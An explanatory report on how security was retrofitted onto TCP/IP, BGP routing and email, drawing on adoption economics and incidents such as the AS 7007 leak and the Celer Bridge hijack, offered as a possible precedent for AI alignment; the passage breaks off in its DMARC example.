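# Insecure-by-design computing foundations as a precedent for AI alignment

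## How computing came to rest on foundations without security

Computing rests on a few old designs. The Internet's core protocols (shared rules for how systems format and exchange data), the email system and the C programming language all date from the 1970s and early 1980s, and came into wide use before anyone had built much security into them. Engineers have been slowly adding the missing protections ever since, and in several cases the work is still unfinished.

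A foundation is a protocol, language or model design with many other systems built on top of it. Retrofitting a foundation means adding a property to it after it is already in wide use. Anyone who does this has to deal with the installed base, meaning all the equipment, code and users that depend on the existing version, and usually has to keep the new version working with the old one (backward compatibility). The installed base also attracts new users, because a product such as the telephone is worth more to each owner when more people have one. Economists call this a network effect. A strong network effect can lead to lock-in, where people keep using a design even though a better one exists, because switching would take too much money or effort.

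*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) argues from the Internet's history that when developers leave security out early, the gaps become harder to fix as adoption grows. The paper is about the new protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other, but its claim, if it holds, could also bear on alignment, the property that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers make a language model in two broad stages. They first pretrain it to predict text, which is the larger and more expensive stage, and then shape its behaviour in post-training, where much of the work on alignment happens. So alignment may be another property that developers left out of a foundation and now have to add on top, with increasing difficulty. Or the likeness may be superficial, because a company can retrain its own model without asking anybody, while nobody has ever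 been able to change the Internet that way. Judging the comparison requires knowing what made security hard to add in the computing cases.

### A network among colleagues

The Internet grew out of ARPANET, a US Defense Department research network that began operating in late 1969 so that scattered research computers could share resources. Bucknall and colleagues recount that an informal group of graduate students designed its first host-to-host protocol. That protocol assumed one uniform network. It did not work across the radio and satellite networks that the department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) went on to build, which failed in different ways and used different sizes of packets, the small blocks into which computers divide data for sending. Two new protocols solved this problem. The Internet Protocol (IP) handles addressing and routing, and the Transmission Control Protocol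 (TCP) reassembles the arriving packets into a reliable stream. On 1 January 1983 the operators permanently disabled the old protocol. They could still replace the whole foundation on a fixed date because so few machines were attached.

Most people on ARPANET were academics or defence contractors, and home access seemed implausible. They also disliked barriers on principle. Bucknall and colleagues quote an early statement objecting that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky" for a little privacy. In Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, Alex McKenzie, an engineer at the ARPANET contractor BBN, gave a more practical reason for the lack of security. He and his colleagues thought they were building a prototype, and they expected somebody to learn from their mistakes later and do it differently.

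*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) provides the clearest evidence of what the designers of TCP/IP cared about. Clark, who had helped design the protocols at MIT, wrote that the main goal was to connect existing networks. He listed seven further goals in order of importance: keep communication going despite the loss of networks or gateways (the machines that pass packets between networks), support several types of service, accommodate a variety of networks, allow distributed management, be cost effective, make it easy to attach new computers, and account for the resources used. Clark insisted that a different order would have produced a different network. Survival came first of the seven and accountability last because the network was designed for military use, and detailed accounts matter less in wartime.

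When Clark republished the paper in 2013 with comments, he pointed out that the word "security" does not occur in the list. The original text gives no hint that failures might be malicious, though the first goal could be read as a special case of security. He found the omission odd and could no longer reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking. Around 2008, he drew up a list of requirements for a possible new architecture and put security first.

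To meet the first goal, that conversations survive the failure of a gateway, the designers kept the record of each conversation in the two computers at its ends. Clark acknowledged that this places more trust in those computers than keeping the record inside the network would. He meant trust that their software works. But a network that relies on the computers at its edge, and makes it easy to attach new ones, is also vulnerable when dishonest people control some of them.

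Encryption would have helped, but in the 1970s and 1980s it was slow and hard to obtain. *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, a reprint of Bellovin's 1989 paper with later comments, cites figures showing that a computer executing a million instructions per second needed 2.3 milliseconds for one encryption with DES, the US government's standard cipher. DES works on 8 bytes at a time, so that computer would have needed nearly 0.3 seconds to encrypt a packet with 1,000 bytes of data. Cryptography in the United States was also largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA) until the 1970s, and the most advanced techniques were secret, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Susan Landau's history, *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), describes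 how the agency then sought control of private-sector communications security from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, followed by battles over the export of cryptography.

It is less certain how much the government's attitude affected TCP/IP itself. *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, a post by the security-training company KnowBe4, relays a Washington Post account in which the NSA resisted encryption in TCP/IP in 1978. In the same post Vint Cerf, who designed the protocols with Robert Kahn, gives a different reason. He had been working on them for five years and wanted to get them built and tested, and stopping to integrate public-key cryptography, which was then new, would have delayed that. He said security "is retrofittable into the internet". Both explanations can be true, but Cerf's would apply to any team in a hurry, while NSA resistance would apply only to a field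 that a government keeps secret.

### What the familiar story leaves out

Bradley Fidler, a historian of the early Internet, told Xconomy that the story of the trusting community is "not wrong, but it's incomplete". Alongside the open research network, the Defense Department worked on an encrypted one for the defence and intelligence communities, which needed a secure network. Design of the encryption system began in 1973, and it was operational by 1976. BBN developed a device called the private line interface around 1973, and *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017) examines it as an early link between cryptography and packet networks. In 1983 the military decided that the growing ARPANET was a security risk and moved its own machines to a separate network. According to Fidler, the classified advances never came at the right time to influence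 the civilian design.

Other accounts also describe early attention to security. Warner and Rutkowski (2019), in *The Untold History of the First Cyber Moonshot*, describe a major and almost unknown initiative of the 1980s to secure public Internet infrastructure, with a team led by the cryptologist Ruth Nelson. Fidler and his co-author Quinn DuPont, quoted in the newsletter Keyed In, complain that historians of networks and historians of cryptography have neglected each other's subjects, which would explain why this work is little known. IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* flatly denies that the designers ignored security, citing a 1981 paper by Jerome Saltzer and colleagues that discussed it at some length. That paper argued for putting functions such as encryption in the communicating computers and keeping the network between them simple.

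Some people in the 1970s knew how to secure a packet network, at least a closed one with a single owner and a budget for special hardware. Their knowledge was classified, and the civilian designers had other priorities and no hostile users to change their minds. The omission of security therefore teaches more than it would if nobody had known how to avoid it.

### The worm and the forged address

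On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It disabled more than 6,000 computers, commonly estimated at about a tenth of the Internet. *A Flaw In The Design* (Timberg, 2015) reports that Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news broke. Within the month, DARPA had set up the CERT Coordination Center, a national team to coordinate the response to such incidents. The worm showed that one could not rely on everybody's good behaviour. It provided less evidence about the protocols, because it exploited flaws in particular programs, which vendors could repair.

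In April 1989 Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, a study of flaws that remain however correctly a programmer implements the protocols. He had nearly finished it before the Morris worm struck in November 1988. His worry came partly from accidents. Somebody had once plugged a new workstation into the wrong cable on the Bell Labs network, and the machine assigned itself the gateway's address. Bellovin reasoned that somebody could also do this on purpose.

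The central flaw is that the network generally does not verify where a packet came from. Every packet carries a source address and a destination address, but *Attack Class*, a tutorial from the University of California, Davis, explains that the gateways along the way mostly look only at the destination. The sender can write any source address, even one that belongs to no machine, and the packet still arrives, just as a letter does with a false return address. This would have been harmless if everyone had treated the source address as an unverified claim. However, widely used tools in Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system treated it as authentication, a check that a party is what it claims to be, and let a user run commands on another computer without a password when the request came from a trusted address. To complete the connection, a forger still had to send back a number contained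 in the reply, which went to the real owner of the address. But Robert Morris, who later wrote the worm, discovered that Berkeley's systems picked these numbers so regularly that an outsider could predict them.

Fifteen years later, Bellovin corrected his own account, which had blamed the protocols too broadly. Trust based on addresses was Berkeley's practice, and no official standard had approved it. TCP's designers never intended it as a secure protocol and never promised that its sequence numbers would be hard to guess. The people who wrote software on top of it made the mistake of assuming a guarantee that did not exist. The same problem can arise with any foundation, because software that relies on a missing guarantee works normally until someone attacks, and every program that relies on it will need repair.

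The repair went slowly. CERT (1995) warned of forged-address attacks in progress and noted that they resembled those in Bellovin's paper from six years earlier. Bellovin eventually devised a remedy that derives the starting number of each connection from a cryptographic function. In 1989 he had dismissed the extra computation this kind of step requires, since a machine needs only one new number per connection. It began to matter with the arrival of very large web servers, for which the rate of new connections is a vital measure of performance. Many vendors settled for random numbers or random increments, which weaken one of TCP's own guarantees about duplicate packets, and the random increments turned out to be easier to guess than they look. In at least this case, waiting made a protection harder to adopt because people had found a new use for the foundation. Bellovin concluded that protocol-level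 problems are generally very hard to fix, especially for anyone who wants to stay compatible with the installed base. He raised similar worries about Internet routing, where forged announcements took longer to appear.

### How TCP/IP beat its official rival

Through the 1980s the main competitor to TCP/IP was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a suite of protocols from the International Organization for Standardization and the international telephone standards committee. The European Community, national telephone administrations, and large vendors including IBM and DEC endorsed it. Bucknall and colleagues attribute its defeat mostly to how its standards were written. OSI's committees, made up of delegations from national bodies, set out to write complete formal specifications before any implementation existed. The specifications grew as the committees accommodated each delegation's interests,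 and vendors had trouble building products that worked with one another.

The TCP/IP community took the opposite approach. Its standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), wanted working implementations along with each proposal, and in 1992 Clark gave it the motto "rough consensus and running code". The first proposal did not even separate TCP from IP; Clark says that such changes came from repeated building and testing before anyone set the standard. Meanwhile, more and more universities had adopted TCP/IP, and by the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over it. Once the World Wide Web took off after 1993, displacing TCP/IP became practically impossible. A few pieces of OSI survived, most notably the format of the digital certificates on which web encryption depends.

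Security does not figure in the usual explanations of why OSI lost, so it would be too simple to call this a victory of insecure design over secure design. The effect on security was indirect. Building and testing early shows whether a design works, and shows it fastest with friendly users, but those users will not reveal a missing protection (programmers know a related pattern as "worse is better"). After OSI lost, there was also no new foundation to adopt. The prototype that McKenzie expected somebody to replace had become permanent, and any security would have to be retrofitted.

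### When a protection spreads by itself

A retrofit on a network needs many separate owners to act, and each of them will ask whether it pays. A simple rule captures the decision. Let c be the cost of adopting a protection. Let s be the benefit that a party gets from it alone, even if nobody else adopts. Let n be the share of parties that have already adopted, from 0 to 1, and let e be the extra benefit when everyone has. A party adopts when

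s + e·n > c

The rule simplifies the model in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), in which users adopt a protocol once its benefit B(x) exceeds its cost c, where x is the fraction of users who have adopted it. The tipping point is the share of adopters at which the two sides of the rule are equal, n = (c − s)/e.

Suppose a protection gives each adopter a benefit of s = 2 on its own, plus up to e = 20 more as others adopt it, at a cost of c = 10. These numbers are illustrative. The first adopter gets a benefit of only 2. The benefit rises to 8 at 30% adoption and equals the cost at 40%, and adoption sustains itself only above that share. Everyone would be better off if all parties adopted, since each would get a benefit of 22, but nobody has a reason to go first. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem. Lowering the cost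 to 6 reduces the threshold to 20%, as does raising s to 6 at the original cost. If s alone exceeds c, there is no threshold and the protection spreads without help.

Authentication is a harder case. Suppose Bob can verify signed messages and receives an unsigned one that claims to come from Alice. If Alice signs everything, the message is a forgery. If she has not adopted signing, it may well be real, and Bob usually has no safe way to find out whether she has. He can accept unsigned messages and lose most of the benefit of authentication, or reject them and lose contact with everyone who has not adopted signing. Ozment and Schechter therefore add a second cost, which is largest when few people have adopted and falls to zero when everyone has. If this cost starts at 10 and falls in proportion to adoption, the total cost is 10 + 10·(1 − n), and the tipping point with the first set of numbers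 moves from 40% to 60%.

The rule is cruder than reality. It assumes that benefits rise in a straight line, whereas Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve that climbs quickly and then flattens, which puts the tipping point earlier. It also treats all parties as alike. In Ozment and Schechter's general model, each user has its own cost and benefit, and adoption proceeds only if users can join in an order in which each one gains at the moment of joining. If that order breaks off, adoption can stall with only the keenest parties protected. But people do reason as the rule describes. For *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, Hu, Peng and Wang (2017) asked email administrators why protections against forged senders had spread so slowly, and one answered that too few others had adopted them to make adoption worthwhile. Only nine administrators took part, after requests to some 4,000,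 so the study cannot show how common this reasoning is. Secure routing may be the purest example. According to *On incremental deployability* (2018), an organisation that deploys it alone bears the cost and gains no security, which puts s at about zero.

Each remedy that Ozment and Schechter list changes part of the inequality. A subsidy lowers c. Bundling the protection with something that early adopters want raises s. A mandate penalises refusal, and a partial mandate needs to cover only enough parties to pass the tipping point. A large organisation can also pass the threshold internally, as companies did when they bought the first fax machines to connect their own offices.

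A protection becomes harder to add as a network grows because the tipping point in the inequality is a fixed share of operators, and that share comes to include more people. If the tipping point is 40%, then 400 of 1,000 operators have to move before the rest follow. With a million operators, 400,000 have to move, in many countries and with no common employer. Paul Vixie, an engineer who worked on the Internet's naming system, described this change in Axios' *We built the internet to be insecure*. When engineers last updated the Internet's main routing protocol, in the 1990s, only a handful of Internet providers cared, and anyone who could get a thousand people to agree to a change could make it. By 2018, so many companies and institutions depended on routing and email that he thought changes to them were almost impossible to enact.

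## Internet routing, which believes what networks announce

The separate networks that make up the Internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. This is the routing protocol that Vixie thought almost impossible to change by 2018. BGP doesn't check whether an announcement is true, so a network can claim addresses that belong to somebody else and receive their traffic. In *A path forward*, Clark, Testart and colleagues (2023) trace the first warning about this weakness to 1982, when an engineer named Rosen pointed out that a single false message in BGP's predecessor could keep traffic from arriving. They count more than 20 proposals to secure BGP over the past 30 years.

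### How a route spreads

An autonomous system (AS) is a network under one administration, such as an Internet provider, a university or a large company. There are about 75,000, each with its own number. Addresses come in blocks called prefixes. An ordinary (IPv4) address has 32 bits, and the prefix 192.0.30.0/23 stands for the 512 addresses that share its first 23 bits, from 192.0.30.0 to 192.0.31.255. A /24 fixes one more bit and holds half as many addresses, so a higher number after the slash means a smaller, more specific block.

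Suppose AS 64500 holds this /23. It announces the prefix to its neighbours with a path containing only its own number. Each neighbour that uses the route adds its number to the front and passes the announcement on. A network three steps away might receive the path "64502 64501 64500", in which the last number is the origin. If a network receives several routes to the same prefix, it has to pick one, and it usually considers first what each would cost or earn. According to Clark and colleagues, the rational choice is a route through a customer, who pays for the traffic, then one through a peer, which exchanges traffic for free, and last one through a provider, who charges for it. Among equally preferred routes, the network usually picks the one with the shortest path.

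Routers compare routes this way only when the routes lead to exactly the same prefix. When prefixes overlap, a router uses the most specific one that contains the destination, regardless of price or path length. Operators find this useful because the holder of a /23 can spread load by announcing one half of it through a second provider.

An attacker can use it too. If AS 64510, on another continent, announces 192.0.31.0/24, a packet for 192.0.31.8 matches both the genuine /23 and the false /24. Every router that has accepted the false route sends the packet to AS 64510, even if that router is adjacent to AS 64500. Packets for 192.0.30.8 match only the /23 and arrive as before. If the attacker had announced the same /23 as the owner, the false route would have had to compete with the genuine one on price and path length, and would probably have captured traffic from only part of the Internet.

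### AS 7007 and the first filters

At about 11:30 on the morning of 25 April 1997, a router at MAI Network Services (AS 7007) received some 23,000 routes from a customer whose announcements MAI did not filter. The router accidentally split the routes into more than 73,000 smaller blocks and stripped out their paths, which *7007 Explanation and Apology* (Bono, 1997) attributed to an "as yet unexplained twist of bits". Every block now appeared to originate at AS 7007, and MAI's carrier, Sprint, accepted them.

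Routers almost everywhere chose the false routes over the real ones because the false routes were more specific. In *7007*, written the same day, Freedman (1997) reported that they had even overridden routes inside one customer's network. He resorted to announcing some customers' addresses in smaller blocks too. MAI unplugged all its equipment at 12:15, but other networks kept passing the false routes around, and Bono took complaints from all over the world until about 4:45 p.m.

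MAI then put filters on all its neighbours. Filtering is the oldest fix, and it requires a list of who holds which addresses. In the 1990s operators built a set of public databases, the Internet Routing Registry, to provide one. Some of these databases do not authenticate what people enter, and attackers have registered other people's addresses there before hijacking them. In 1998 the IETF added an option for authenticating the messages between two neighbouring routers. This stops an outsider from tampering with a connection between two honest networks, but it would not have stopped AS 7007, because its neighbours already knew who was sending the routes. Clark and colleagues note that the IETF did not at first consider network operators an important threat.

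### Signed origins

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a better list because it relies on the five regional registries that hand out addresses, so only the holder of a prefix can publish records about it. The holder signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), which names the AS that may originate the prefix and the smallest block it may announce. Other networks download these records and check incoming announcements against them, a step called route origin validation.

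If AS 64500 has signed a ROA for 192.0.30.0/23 and allowed nothing smaller, the false /24 from AS 64510 fails validation because its origin is wrong and the block is too specific. A network that validates routes will drop it. If no ROA covers a prefix, validation returns "unknown" and the network accepts the route as it always did.

The weakness is that a signature protects its owner only when other networks check it. A network that checks protects its own and its customers' outgoing traffic, but it takes on a risk. One provider, BIT, told Li, Lin and colleagues (*RoVista*, 2023) that it turned checking on in early 2018, then withdrew it from its entire network after a bug in its Juniper routers crashed the routing software. Other networks check most routes but accept invalid ones from their own customers, since dropping a paying customer's traffic could cost them money. Mistakes in signing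 also do damage. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* mentions a misconfigured ROA that took down North Korea's tiny internet.

Even if every network signed and checked, a network could still lie about the rest of the path. The IETF standard for origin validation acknowledges this and recommends thinking of origin validation "more as a protection against misconfiguration than as true 'security'".

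### The hijack that passed the check

On 17 August 2022 an attacker passed origin validation by naming the legitimate network as the origin of a false route. The target was Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service that depended on servers at Amazon addresses. *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026), an article by Ipregistry, which sells address data, reconstructs the case from analyses by the monitoring company Kentik and the exchange Coinbase.

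Amazon was announcing 44.224.0.0/11, a block of about two million addresses. The attacker used the network of a British hosting company, AS 209243, to announce 44.235.216.0/24, a block of 256 addresses inside Amazon's, with the path "209243 14618". AS 14618 belongs to Amazon, which had authorised it to originate blocks as small as a /24 in that range. Origin validation checks only the last number in the path and the size of the block. Both were correct, so even a network that checked would have accepted the route, and routers preferred it to Amazon's because its block was smaller. For almost two and a half hours the attacker sent users to a fake version of the site and stole roughly $235,000.

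Amazon could have made this attack harder by issuing ROAs that allowed nothing smaller than the /11, which would have made the forged /24 invalid. The attacker could still have announced the whole /11 with Amazon's number at the end of the path, but that route would have competed with Amazon's own and been one step longer. Current advice is for operators to authorise only the blocks they announce.

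### Signing the whole path

Catching a forged path requires evidence for every step in it. An IETF working group began designing a protocol for this in 2006, and it became a standard, BGPsec, in 2017. Under BGPsec, each network signs the announcement along with the number of the neighbour that will receive it. To forge the Celer route, the attacker would have needed an announcement of it that Amazon had signed for AS 209243, and Amazon never signed one.

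BGPsec is demanding to operate because every router needs its own certified key and has to sign and verify route announcements at each hop. Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, who surveyed 15 years of work on routing security, think that modern routers can handle the computation and that the complexity of running such systems is now the larger obstacle. They still describe BGPsec as "essentially undeployed". One reason is that a single network without BGPsec strips the signatures from any path that crosses it.

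Every network on a path must sign for the chain to be unbroken, so the benefit comes very late in adoption. If a share n of networks, chosen at random, has adopted BGPsec, a path through four networks is fully signed with probability n⁴, which is 6% at 50% adoption and 66% at 90%. With the illustrative numbers used earlier for the adoption rule, this would move the tipping point from 40% to about 80%. Adoption need not be random, though. A few very large carriers appear on many paths, and in 2011 Gill, Schapira and Goldberg proposed that those carriers adopt first, perhaps under regulation, so that competition for traffic would lead the rest to follow.

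Two years later Goldberg and Schapira helped to show why this would probably fail. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, simulated attacks on a map of the Internet from September 2012 with 39,056 networks. They assumed that signed origins were already in place everywhere. An attacker m then claims to be a direct neighbour of a victim d, as in the Celer case but without the smaller block. For a set S of networks that sign paths, let h(m, d, S) be the share of the other networks that still choose a genuine route to d. The measure of security is the average over all attackers and victims:

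H(S) = average of h(m, d, S) over all pairs (m, d)

At least 60% of networks still choose the real path when nobody signs paths. Signed origins force the attacker to put the victim's network number at the end of the false path. This makes the false path one step longer, so most networks choose the real one.

How much path signing can add to this depends on how operators weigh a signed route against a cheap or short one. To find the largest share of networks that could avoid the attacker, Lychev and colleagues calculated the share that would follow the attacker no matter which other networks signed, and subtracted it from 100%. They combined this with a survey of 100 operators, 29 of whom did not answer the question about ranking routes.

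| Where the operator ranks a signed route | Operators who would do this | Ceiling on H | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above everything else | 10% | about 100% | about 40 points |
| Below price, above path length | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Below price and path length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

The most popular policy therefore gains the least. In one case on the map, a web-hosting company normally reaches the carrier Level 3 over a signed route through a provider it pays. During the attack, a peer offers it a free route that is unsigned and false. The company cannot refuse all unsigned routes, because much of the Internet has no signed ones. Under either of the two lower rankings, it takes the free route. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack.

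Downgrades also undermine the plan to secure the largest carriers first. Most networks reach those carriers through a paid provider, the kind of route they rank lowest, so almost any false route ranks higher. When the 13 largest carriers and all their small customers (about a fifth of all networks) signed their announcements, H for those networks rose by less than 0.2 points under the two lower rankings of security. With half of all networks signing, the average gain was about 24 points if operators ranked security first and far smaller otherwise.

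Sometimes the protection harmed networks that did not use it. In one simulated attack, the provider of a small Polish network switched to a signed route that was longer than its old one. The Polish network, which did not sign, then received a genuine path of six steps and a false path of five, and chose the shorter, false one.

These are simulations, and the survey asked operators what they would do with a protocol they had not yet run. The main trends held when Lychev and colleagues added more than 550,000 links that the map might have missed. Path signing itself also performed better than the low numbers suggest. When operators ranked security first and half the networks signed, about 97% of networks kept a genuine route to a victim that signed. The cryptography works, but operators have commercial reasons not to act on its results during a long transition.

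### Listing one's providers

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) takes less work because it does not require a signature on every announcement. Each network publishes one signed list of its providers in the RPKI. Other networks compare each step of a path with these lists, and can reject the path if a network appears to have passed its routes up to a provider it does not list. If AS 14618 had published a list without the British hosting company, a network that checked could have rejected the Celer route.

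ASPA also helps with route leaks, in which a customer passes routes from one provider on to another and accidentally ends up carrying traffic between them. Leaked routes have correct origins, so origin validation does not catch them. Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which adoption by well-placed networks would cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%.

Partial deployment hurts ASPA less than BGPsec, because a network's list of providers is useful even when other networks on the path have not published theirs. An attacker can still try a longer forged path through one of the victim's real providers, though a longer path attracts less traffic. Neither protocol can show that packets travel along the announced path.

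### How much of this is in use in 2026

Articles on routing security, including Ipregistry's, often quote percentages for signing, checking and ASPA together. Ipregistry's figures come from different years and measure different things. Its signing and ASPA figures are from an automated report by the carrier Hurricane Electric. The *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counts signed prefixes independently, so it can be used to check the signing figure. The earlier ASPA figure comes from the engineer Job Snijders's review of 2025 for APNIC (2026).

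The familiar 12.3% figure for checking dates from September 2023, although Ipregistry repeats it without a date in 2026, as do Servillo and colleagues. Li and colleagues obtained it by testing whether computers in each network could reach addresses that only an unauthorised network was announcing. If they could reach none, the network counted as fully protected, whether the network or its providers did the checking. Chung's *RoVista+* separates these two cases. His team announces its own prefix, gives one validation server at a time a ROA that contradicts the announcement, and watches which networks lose contact and when. Networks behind a provider that filters lose contact at the same moment as the provider.

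| What the figure counts | Date | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes with a signed origin | 26 July 2026 | 67.16% | Hurricane Electric, in Ipregistry |
| IPv4 prefixes with a valid signed origin | 20 June 2026 | 66.6% | APNIC |
| Networks fully protected by checking | September 2023 | 12.3% of 28,314 | Li and colleagues |
| Networks fully protected, newer method | February 2026 | 13.5% of 21,827 | Chung |
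| Networks that do their own checking | February 2026 | 5.2% of 21,827 | Chung |
| Networks with an ASPA record | January 2026 | about 0.5% | Snijders, for APNIC |
| Networks with an ASPA record | 26 July 2026 | 2.54% of 87,892 | Hurricane Electric, in Ipregistry |

The two figures for full protection come from different methods and different sets of networks, so the gap between them is not evidence of growth. Li and colleagues did find growth within their own study, from 6.3% in December 2021. The ASPA counts also differ. Servillo and colleagues report 1,314 records, while Hurricane Electric reported 2,229 in July. Both numbers count the lists that networks have published and do not measure how many networks check them. The specification was still unfinished in January, when Snijders thought it might appear in late 2026.

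Much of this year's rise in signing came from China. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) put global coverage at almost 60% in late 2025, and APNIC's count for 28 March was still 60.0% of IPv4 prefixes. Between April and July, China's national registry published ROAs for the country's major providers, and Kentik reports that Chinese coverage rose from 4% to 81%. One registry working with a few very large companies did in less than four months what had taken most of the world's operators, each deciding alone, years to do. Signing is the easier half of the retrofit, but the episode suggests that the number of independent decisions slows a retrofit at least as much as the engineering does.

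Concentration also helps with checking, so 13.5% understates the protection. A large carrier that drops false routes protects every customer behind it. By September 2023, 16 of the 17 largest carriers were blocking at least 94% of the test routes used by Li and colleagues, and Kentik finds that invalid routes now rarely spread beyond a third of the Internet. A good deal of traffic is still misdirected, however. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) traced the paths that packets took towards prefixes with invalid announcements. The share of traces that headed for the wrong network fell from 17.9% to 14.0% during the study. Part of the fall probably came from individual carriers such as Angola Cables, which seems to have tightened its checks on newer-style (IPv6) addresses one April. The share of affected prefixes seen through its network that had misdirected traffic fell from 45.4% before the change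 to 20.1% a day later, and averaged 5.0% after another week.

Clark and colleagues propose a "zone of trust", a connected group of providers that verify what their customers announce and so protect everyone who buys service from a member. Providers could then sell this security, which would give them more reason to join before the rest of the world does. The plan depends heavily on members keeping their promises. An existing voluntary scheme, Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, covered only 1.3% of networks in May 2023, and a study of its members a year earlier found that 16% of the participating providers broke its filtering rule.

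## Email, which lets senders name themselves

Under the original email protocol, a mail server accepts a sender's claimed identity without checking it, much as a BGP router accepts a claim about who holds an address. Since the mid-2000s engineers have added several checks to email, all optional under the standards. In 2024 two of the largest mail providers began requiring them for bulk mail sent to their users.

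### A delivery in 1982

Mail servers pass messages to each other with the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). In *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, Postel (1982) wrote that the protocol's objective was to transfer mail "reliably and efficiently". He illustrated it with a message from Smith, at a computer named Alpha, to Jones, Green and Brown at a computer named Beta.

Alpha connects to Beta and sends the command HELO with its own name. Beta receives only whatever name Alpha supplies, although Postel wrote that this exchange ensures that each computer is communicating with the intended one. Alpha then sends the command MAIL with Smith's address, and Beta replies "OK". Alpha sends one RCPT command for each recipient. Beta accepts Jones and Brown and refuses Green, who has no mailbox there. After the command DATA, Alpha sends the message and ends it with a line containing only a full stop.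 Beta confirms, and must then deliver the message or report the failure.

The sender's address appears twice in this exchange. The address in the MAIL command is the envelope sender, where servers send error reports. The "From" line, which mail programs show to the reader, is in the message that follows DATA, along with the date and subject. Postel noted that the envelope addresses need not appear in the message. Alpha could put any address in either place and Beta would still reply "OK". SMTP had a command for verifying a user name, but the sending computer used it to check whether a recipient existed.

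The two addresses can differ for honest reasons. An assistant may write on behalf of a manager, or a company may want error reports to go to a special mailbox. In *SMTP*, a revision of the standard, Klensin (2008) therefore called most efforts to stop people from entering addresses other than their own "largely misguided". He also admitted that SMTP mail is "inherently insecure", since even a fairly casual user can fool a naive recipient about where a message came from. In his view, real security came only from protecting the message itself from author to reader, for instance with a digital signature.

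### Spam, and a protection that needed no partners

For email's first fifteen years or so, people rarely forged addresses except as a prank, because they had little to gain. Spam (unwanted bulk mail) gave senders a reason to forge them. Spammers first made up random addresses. When receivers began to refuse mail from domains that did not exist, spammers switched to real addresses, often from the same lists as their targets, and the owners of those addresses received the error reports. Spammers also hid the origin of their mail by passing it through strangers' servers, which SMTP had encouraged to relay messages for anybody. Klensin noted that some sites responded by relaying only for known sources.

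Filtering was the obvious defence. A filter estimates from a message's content and origin whether the recipient wants it, and it helps whoever installs it even if nobody else has one. In the adoption rule given earlier, s exceeds c and there is no tipping point, so filters could spread without operators having to agree. But filters block some wanted messages and let through some unwanted ones, and spammers adapt to them.

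Kumaran (2023) wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing (messages that impersonate someone to obtain passwords or money) and malware. At 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still get through. This is Google's own count for one provider, and it combines harmless advertising with fraud, so it gives little idea of the financial cost.

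### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Filters work better when they can identify a message's true sender. But email was already in wide use, and engineers did not want to break it. CircleID's *Root of All Email* (2008) explains that they published sender authentication in separate documents, adding to the existing system without creating unnecessary incompatibilities. Servers that don't use these protections can still send and receive mail.

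The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), published in 2006, lets the owner of a domain such as bank.example list the servers that may send mail for it. The owner puts the list in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that translates names into network addresses. A receiving server looks up the domain of the envelope sender, rather than the domain in the "From" line, and checks whether the connecting machine is on the list.

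DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) followed in 2007. The sending server adds a cryptographic signature to the message and names the domain that signed it. The domain's owner publishes the public key for checking the signature in the DNS. A valid signature shows that somebody with the domain's private key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. But any domain may sign, including one with no connection to the address in the "From" line.

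Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC), first published in 2015, closes this gap by bringing in the "From" line. A message passes if at least one of two conditions holds:

(SPF passes AND the envelope domain matches the "From" domain)
OR
(DKIM passes AND the signing domain matches the "From" domain)

The domain's owner can require the names to be identical, or accept any name within the same organisation, so that mail.bank.example matches bank.example. The owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to do one of three things with messages that fail: take no action ("none"), treat them as suspicious, usually by putting them in the spam folder ("quarantine"), or refuse them ("reject"). Receivers can send the owner regular reports showing who has been sending mail in the domain's name.

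DMARC partly solves Bob's problem with Alice's unsigned message. He can look up her policy, and if she asks for rejection, a message that fails DMARC's check is probably forged. This works only if Alice's genuine messages pass the check when they reach him, and some do not.

### One forgery and two honest messages

Suppose bank.example uses SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and asks receivers to reject messages that fail. An attacker sends a message with the bank's address in the "From" line, but uses his own domain for the envelope and the signature. He has set up SPF and DKIM correctly for that domain, so both checks pass. DMARC fails because his domain doesn't match the bank's. Without DMARC, the message could have passed every check and still shown the reader the bank's address.

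Suppose the bank writes to a customer at a university alumni address, which forwards her mail to a mailbox elsewhere. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the latest version of the standard, uses this example. The university forwards the message with the bank still named as envelope sender. SPF fails because the message reaches her mailbox provider from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list. But the university has not changed the message, so the bank's signature is still valid and DMARC passes.

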